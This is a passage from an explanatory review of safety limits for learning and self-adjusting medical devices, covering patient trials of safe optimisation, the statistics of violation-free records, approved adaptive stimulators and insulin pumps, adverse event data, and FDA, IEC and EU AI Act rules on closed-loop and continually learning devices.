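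They rated three of the program's patterns as unsafe because the legs moved too much, though without pain or injury. Selectivity improved by between 0.10 and 0.38 for seven of the eight muscles and did not change for the right hip flexor. The three violations were mild partly because the patient was sitting down. The same leg movements could make a standing person fall, so a limit that is adequate for choosing settings while the patient sits may be too loose when the patient uses those settings standing up.

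### A knee that learns while its wearer walks

The programs above looked for one good setting. Wen, Si, Huang and colleagues have come closer to full reinforcement learning on a person. Since 2019 they have used reinforcement learning to tune a robotic knee prosthesis while the wearer walks. They set bounds on the wearer's gait, and a reset rule applies if the gait leaves them.

Because these limits are on the body's state, a reset can prevent a series of bad steps but not the first one. How much the learner may change the knee at once determines whether that first step is a slight limp or a fall. A designer could cap each change and have the wearer hold a handrail until learning has finished.

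### What counted as harm

In all of these experiments, "safe" referred to something the researchers could observe within minutes, such as comfort, memory or the size of a movement, so slow tissue damage would not have counted as a violation. Dastin-van Rijn and colleagues examined the rats' brains afterwards, but report doing so only to check where the electrodes were. With some extra laboratory work, other researchers could use the same tissue to look for injury.

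Comfort is an especially weak measure in people with spinal cord injuries, who often have little feeling below the injury. A painless trial could still strain a joint or a muscle. Wei and colleagues partly dealt with this by also asking the therapists for a rating, but therapists can only judge what they can see.

The amount of stimulation was also small. The 441 patterns that HdSafeBO chose delivered less than six minutes of stimulation in total, or about 3,500 pulses. A half-hour session at the same rate would deliver 18,000 pulses. The month of trials therefore provides almost no evidence about how the patient would respond to using one of the new patterns every day.

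Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. When a specialist enters each setting or a therapist watches each trial, the study tests the program and the clinician together. Researchers could separate their effects by recording every setting that a clinician refused, changed or stopped early.

### What zero violations can show

Suppose that every trial has the same probability *p* of a violation and that the trials are independent. The chance of completing *n* trials without a violation is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

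(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation is good for about 30 trials or more and slightly too high for fewer. The table uses the exact formula for several records with no violations, and the equivalent calculation for HdSafeBO's three violations.

| Record | Violations | Highest risk per trial compatible with it |
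|---|---|---|
| 8 trials | 0 | 31% |
| 15 trials | 0 | 18% |
| 100 trials | 0 | 3.0% |
| 564 trials (StageOpt) | 0 | 0.5% |
| 441 trials (HdSafeBO) | 3 | 1.7% |

A risk of 0.5% per trial may be acceptable when a therapist is present and the worst likely result is a twitch. It is far too high for an unsupervised policy that acts every two seconds, which would commit more than 200 violations a day. Showing that the average is below one a day would take about 130,000 independent trials without a violation.

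The risk also varies from trial to trial because the program chooses what to test. It is highest when the program first tries a new kind of setting and lowest when it returns to familiar ones. StageOpt had finished expanding its set of safe patterns after 300 to 400 trials, so its last 150 to 250 trials mostly used patterns it had already classified as safe. If only the first 300 trials count as tests of the limit, the bound rises from 0.5% to 1%.

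### Why trials on one patient count for less

The calculation assumes independent trials, but repeated trials on one person share the same electrode position, injury and pain tolerance. Trials on the same day also share the patient's medication, fatigue and mood. A patient with an unusually high pain tolerance might complete hundreds of trials without discomfort with an algorithm that would hurt another patient on the tenth.

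Statisticians often describe this overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if trials on the same person are no more alike than trials on different people, and 1 if they always give the same result. As a rough guide, *n* trials on one person are then worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the study of averages and is less exact for rare events, but it shows how quickly the evidence shrinks. Nobody has measured ρ for these experiments, so the values in the table are only examples.

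| Correlation between trials, ρ | Independent trials that 564 are worth | Highest risk compatible with no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 564 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 85 | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% |

The correlation matters less for predicting the same patient's next trial than for predicting how a new patient will fare. A long record without violations helps predict the same patient's next trial, as long as the program stays near settings it has already tried and the patient's condition doesn't change. For predicting whether a new patient will get through a whole search unharmed, StageOpt's record is one success in one patient. By the formula above, that is compatible with up to 95% of patients having at least one violation.

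Testing more patients would lower that figure, but running more trials on the same patient wouldn't. If 60 people each completed ten trials with no violations, the total would be 600 trials, only slightly more than StageOpt's 564. But that result would show with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of similar patients would have a violation in a search of that length. Getting the figure below 1% would take about 300 patients without a violation.

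## The record of approved automatic devices and the rules they meet

Patients use approved self-adjusting devices at home for months or years, without a researcher watching each command. The stimulators among these devices follow fixed rules, so their record is good evidence of how command limits work with a simple controller, but weak evidence about a policy that explores.

### A brain stimulator with two thresholds

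On 20 February 2025 the FDA approved adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease on Medtronic's Percept implants. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes how the implant adjusts stimulation. The implant measures brain activity between 8 and 30 cycles per second and compares it with thresholds the clinician chose. In the dual-threshold mode, it raises the stimulation amplitude when the signal is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the signal is below the lower threshold, and holds it steady in between. The single-threshold mode has no middle zone and reacts faster by default.

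The rule changes only the amplitude. The clinician must set upper and lower amplitude limits based on what is safe for that patient, and can also set how long a change takes, from a quarter of a second to 30 minutes. The amplitude limits are hard command limits, but the clinician can set the upper one as high as 25.5 milliamperes, several times what most patients receive. With 60-microsecond pulses on a contact of 0.06 square centimetres, that amplitude gives a charge density of 25.5 microcoulombs per square centimetre, which is still under the approved limit of 30. A clinician could therefore mistakenly choose a setting that causes severe side effects without exceeding the tissue limit.

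Patients can pause the adaptive mode with a handheld controller. The implant then returns to a constant amplitude that the clinician has programmed, instead of switching off. The device description includes no automatic switch to this fallback mode, so much of the protection depends on the patient noticing that something is wrong. The FDA rules out the system for people who can't operate the controller and have nobody to help them.

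Some faults would be hard for a patient to recognise. If someone has two separate stimulators, one may pick up the other's pulses and adjust to those instead of to brain signals, while every command stays within the limits. Medtronic's trial excluded patients with two stimulators, and according to the label, clinicians should not use the adaptive mode in them.

### Spinal stimulators that listen to the nerve

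Saluda Medical's Evoke, which the FDA approved on 28 February 2022 for chronic pain, works much faster and can adjust the current after every pulse. It is one of the spinal stimulators mentioned earlier that keep the nerve fibres' response near a target. Innolitics' *Saluda Medical Evoke SCS System*, a copy of the regulatory file, gives a maximum of 250 pulses per second in this mode. The clinician sets the target, and the patient can adjust it only within limits the clinician has stored on the stimulator. A fault in the handheld controller therefore can't raise these limits by itself. The brain stimulation and propofol trials described earlier reported no such internal limit.

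The hardware's maximum settings offer much less protection. Evoke can deliver pulses of up to 12.5 milliamperes per output and up to 1,000 microseconds, through contacts of 0.124 square centimetres. A pulse at both maxima through one contact would carry 12.5 microcoulombs per phase, about four times the limit under Shannon's rule with *k* at 1.85. The published table of outputs gives no combined limit on charge, although the software may enforce one.

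Evoke also has a fixed-output mode, in which the output stays at the level set with the remote control, according to the FDA's *Evoke Spinal Cord Stimulation (SCS) System*. This mode doesn't need recordings from the nerve, so it is a natural fallback if recording fails.

The evidence that the automatic mode helps is fairly strong. In a double-blind trial of 134 people, 82.3% of those with automatic adjustment had their pain reduced by at least half after three months without taking more pain medicine, compared with 60.3% of those with fixed output. Medtronic (2024) announced approval of a second device of this kind, its Inceptiv stimulator, which senses signals along the spinal cord and adjusts the stimulation in real time.

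### Insulin pumps that adapt to their user

Some automated insulin pumps go further and change the rule itself. The iLet, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, starts from little more than the user's body weight and then adapts its doses to how the user's glucose responds. The Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the user's daily insulin requirement each time the user changes the disposable pump. The algorithm determines how far to adapt, while the user or clinician chooses a glucose target from a limited range.

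When glucose readings stop, the Omnipod 5 uses the lower of two background insulin rates, its own estimate or the one programmed by hand. The iLet continues with a rate based on what it has learned and relies on fingerstick readings. Choosing the lower rate makes sense for insulin because too much is the more urgent danger, but it would be a poor rule for a brain stimulator, since symptoms return when stimulation is too low.

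These pumps learn while treating the patient, but only from doses they would have given anyway. They don't vary a dose to test its effect, so they don't explore in the sense used here.

None of the five devices described above explores by reinforcement learning, but they do not cover the whole market, and public records often lack the detail needed to tell whether a device does. For example, the FDA approved an Assisted Programming Module for Evoke on 3 December 2024. The regulatory entry reproduced in beudamed's *Stimulator, Spinal-Cord, Totally Implanted For Pain Relief* states that the module required changes to the programming software and the implant's firmware, but does not explain how the module picks settings. It could use a learning algorithm or a simple checklist.

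### What the brain stimulation trial recorded

The trial behind Medtronic's approval, which enrolled 85 people at ten centres, shows how much variation between patients clinicians must still handle with an approved device. Initial screening found no usable brain signal in 12 of the 85. In the main group of patients whose implants clinicians could set up, 19% found the single-threshold mode unacceptable and 13% the dual-threshold mode, because of side effects or weaker relief.

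The trial recorded 510 adverse events in 67 people and classed 155 of the events as related to stimulation. The table shows when most of these occurred. Its last column is calculated from the published counts and the approximate length of each phase.

| Phase | People | Length | Stimulation-related events | People affected | Events per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stimulation | 85 | About 1 month | 4 | 4 | 0.05 |
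| Setting up the adaptive mode | 70 | Up to 2 months | 75 | 39 | At least 0.5 |
| Evaluation | 60 | 1 or 2 months | 23 | 17 | 0.2 |
| Long-term follow-up | 59 | About 10 months | 24 | 17 | 0.04 |

A further 29 events affected 15 of the 54 people who then kept the adaptive mode until its approval.

Setting up the device meant trying different thresholds, limits and speeds of change, partly in the clinic and partly at home. During this human-led exploration, more than half of the patients had at least one stimulation-related event, most commonly dyskinesia (involuntary movement), with 22 events in 16 people. Clinicians temporarily paused the adaptive mode at 48 visits in this phase. A learning program that took over the search would be exploring the same uncertain settings in the same patients, without a clinician's judgement about which settings to skip.

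The fall in adverse events after setup is encouraging, but part of it may come from how the trial counted them. The trial counted a patient's complaint as an adverse event if it led to reprogramming, so phases with more adjustment visits would tend to produce more events. Some of the patients who did badly had also left the trial by the time events fell.

The causes are also uncertain. Falls were the most frequent event, with 88 in 34 people, but the investigators linked only four to stimulation. People with advanced Parkinson's disease often fall, and no group stayed on constant stimulation throughout for comparison. One physician withdrew a patient who had fallen after receiving higher stimulation overall in the adaptive mode, but could not show that the stimulation caused the fall. The only serious events classed as device-related were a fall and a spinal fracture in one person.

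The benefit is also less certain than the reported success rates suggest. The FDA reports success in 91% of patients in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode, but a patient could lose almost two good hours a day compared with constant stimulation and still count as a success. The rates also exclude people who had already found the mode unacceptable. Including them lowers the rates to 79% and 64%, respectively. The researchers changed the definition of success after the fact, which ruled out a formal statistical test. Medtronic's *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA)* (2025) says the trial demonstrates effectiveness. Patients gained an average of 1.3 good hours a day in the dual-threshold mode, but they all knew they had switched to the new treatment.

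### Reports and recalls after approval

Once a device is on sale, most of the safety evidence comes from recalls and from reports that makers, hospitals and patients send to regulators. These can reveal faults that no trial was large enough to find. In 2024, Tandem corrected a phone app for its insulin pump after repeated crashes and restarts drained the pump's battery, which could shut the pump down. More than 200 injuries and no deaths were reported. The dosing algorithm wasn't at fault, and a cap on each dose could not have helped, because the harm came from missed insulin.

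A software error can stop a pump from delivering insulin. A sensor that reads too high can lead the pump to give insulin the patient does not need, and a wrong setting can make a sound rule harmful. In the last two cases the policy would be acting as designed, so checking only its code would miss both faults.

Adverse event reports are poor evidence of how often these problems happen. They don't include the number of users, so 200 injuries could mean one for every 50 users if there are 10,000, or one for every 5,000 if there are a million. Many injuries also go unreported, while a well-publicised recall can prompt a rush of reports about old ones. A report of low glucose rarely shows whether the cause was the sensor, the algorithm, a missed meal or an extra dose the user gave by hand.

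A device that kept learning would make these reports harder to interpret. If a thousand people use the same fixed software, ten similar complaints point to a common fault. But if each person's device has learned a different policy, investigators would need to know which version was running at the time of each injury, what it had learned from, and which commands the safety filter had changed.

### The FDA's guidance on closed loops

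The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. Its recommendations aren't binding. It says implants may need additional safeguards, for example because they are used long-term.

Its suggested limits closely resemble those a safety filter would enforce. They include upper and lower bounds on what the device delivers, a bound on how fast delivery changes, and a bound on the total delivered over time. The total includes what the body has not yet responded to, much like counting the insulin still active under the skin. An example of a lower bound is that an anaesthesia machine that controls oxygen should never deliver a mixture with less than 21% oxygen.

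Under the guidance, makers should consider how patients differ and how each patient changes over time, in both normal and worst-case conditions. They should also consider effects on variables the device does not control, such as the fall in blood pressure that anaesthetics can cause. Moore and colleagues' propofol policy did not account for blood pressure, so it would have needed other safeguards to meet this recommendation.

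The FDA illustrates fallback modes with a drug pump whose sensor comes loose. The pump could switch to a rate fixed in advance, raise an alarm, and show the clinician how much drug it has given and why it switched. Before automatic control resumes, the pump should prompt the clinician for any treatment given in the meantime. Without that information, a cap on the total dose would start from the wrong total. The maker also has to consider how long a person needs to react, which matters more for a patient asleep at home than for one in an operating theatre.

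A controller that works well can hide a patient's decline. If a patient is bleeding, for example, a device can keep blood pressure normal by giving more and more of a drug. The pressure alarm doesn't sound because the pressure never falls, but the rising dose is a sign of trouble. The guidance therefore recommends that devices display what they have delivered and warn when delivery stays at its maximum for longer than expected. A learning policy needs the same display, since a drift in its commands may be the first sign of a change in the patient or a fault in what it has learned.

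The FDA says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and asks makers to discuss such designs with the agency. It still asks them to describe the model and its training, and to show that the people whose data they used represent the intended patients. A maker that trained its policy on one simulated 21-year-old man would struggle to show this. The guidance also recommends stress tests under worst-case conditions on the "final finished device". If the policy updates itself every night instead of staying frozen, it has no final version, so the maker would have to test the range of policies it could become.

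### The international standard

The guidance refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10 for much of the detail. This international standard for developing closed-loop medical equipment covers alarms, fallback modes, the logging of variables, and disturbances such as a meal or a change of posture. It also requires makers to specify how quickly the controlled variable reaches its target, how far it overshoots, and how close to the target it then stays.

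Learning can change all of these figures. Take a simplified spinal stimulator that corrects its current after each pulse by *K* times the gap between the target and the measured nerve response. If each milliampere changes the response by *g*, then

next gap = (1 − *Kg*) × current gap.

The gap shrinks only if *Kg* is between 0 and 2, and the response overshoots if *Kg* is above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 1 while the patient stands and 3 while the patient lies down, when the spinal cord sits closer to the electrodes. A program that learned only while the patient stood would favour a *K* of 1, which closes the gap in one step. When the patient lies down, each step multiplies the gap by −2, so it doubles and changes direction every time until the current swings between the clinician's limits, with every command still permitted.

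If the maker instead capped *K* at one-third, the response would not overshoot for any *g* from 1 to 3. Engineers could check this before sale by testing the ends of both ranges, in simulation and then on the hardware. The program could keep learning below the cap, and the test results would still apply. If *g* rose above 3, they would no longer apply because the response would start to overshoot, and above 6 the errors would grow. The device would therefore also need to detect a patient outside the tested range and switch to its fallback mode. A neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers has no such short list of worst cases to test.

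### Changes approved in advance

Ordinary approval is slow for software that changes often. Saluda submitted the change for its programming module on 1 June 2023 and waited 18 months for a decision. In that time, a policy that updated itself daily would have gone through about 550 versions.

Since late 2022, US law has let a maker ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. This suits learning in batches, since a company could pool recordings from many epilepsy implants, train a new policy, run the agreed tests and send the policy to every device. Software can already change how an implanted device works. Medtronic's adaptive feature was dormant in Percept implants before its approval, and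 clinicians can now turn it on in people who already have one.

Learning on each patient fits the plan less well, because nobody would be there to run the tests before each update. The plan would have to cover a learning procedure instead of a list of new versions, and set fixed limits on what the procedure can change. The device would need to run its own checks, keep the previous version, and return to it when a check fails.

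The European Union's AI Act similarly allows systems that keep learning to change without a new assessment if the maker specified the changes at the first one. As adopted in 2024, the Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act also requires makers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it learns from. For instance, an insulin policy that avoids large doses collects no evidence that a large dose would now be safe.

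### Freezing a policy or letting it adapt

The main reason to freeze a policy before sale is that every test, trial and injury report then provides evidence about the same policy. This matters most for rare harms, which may take hundreds of patients to detect. Freezing also prevents a run of misleading readings from corrupting the policy and makes it easier to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

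But a frozen policy can go out of date as a child's insulin needs grow or a patient's brain signals drift. Someone then has to adjust the device, and those adjustments also carry risks. In Medtronic's trial, patients made 132 unscheduled visits for reprogramming related to adverse events. A device that made small corrections itself might spare patients some of these visits and the weeks of poor treatment that can precede them.

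Bounded adaptation, in which the device adjusts a few numbers within a range its maker has tested, keeps much of the benefit of both fixed and freely adapting controllers. A clinician should make any change to the outer limits, such as a pump's maximum dose. A pump that could raise its own maximum might do so because of high readings from a faulty sensor, which can look the same as a growing child's greater need.
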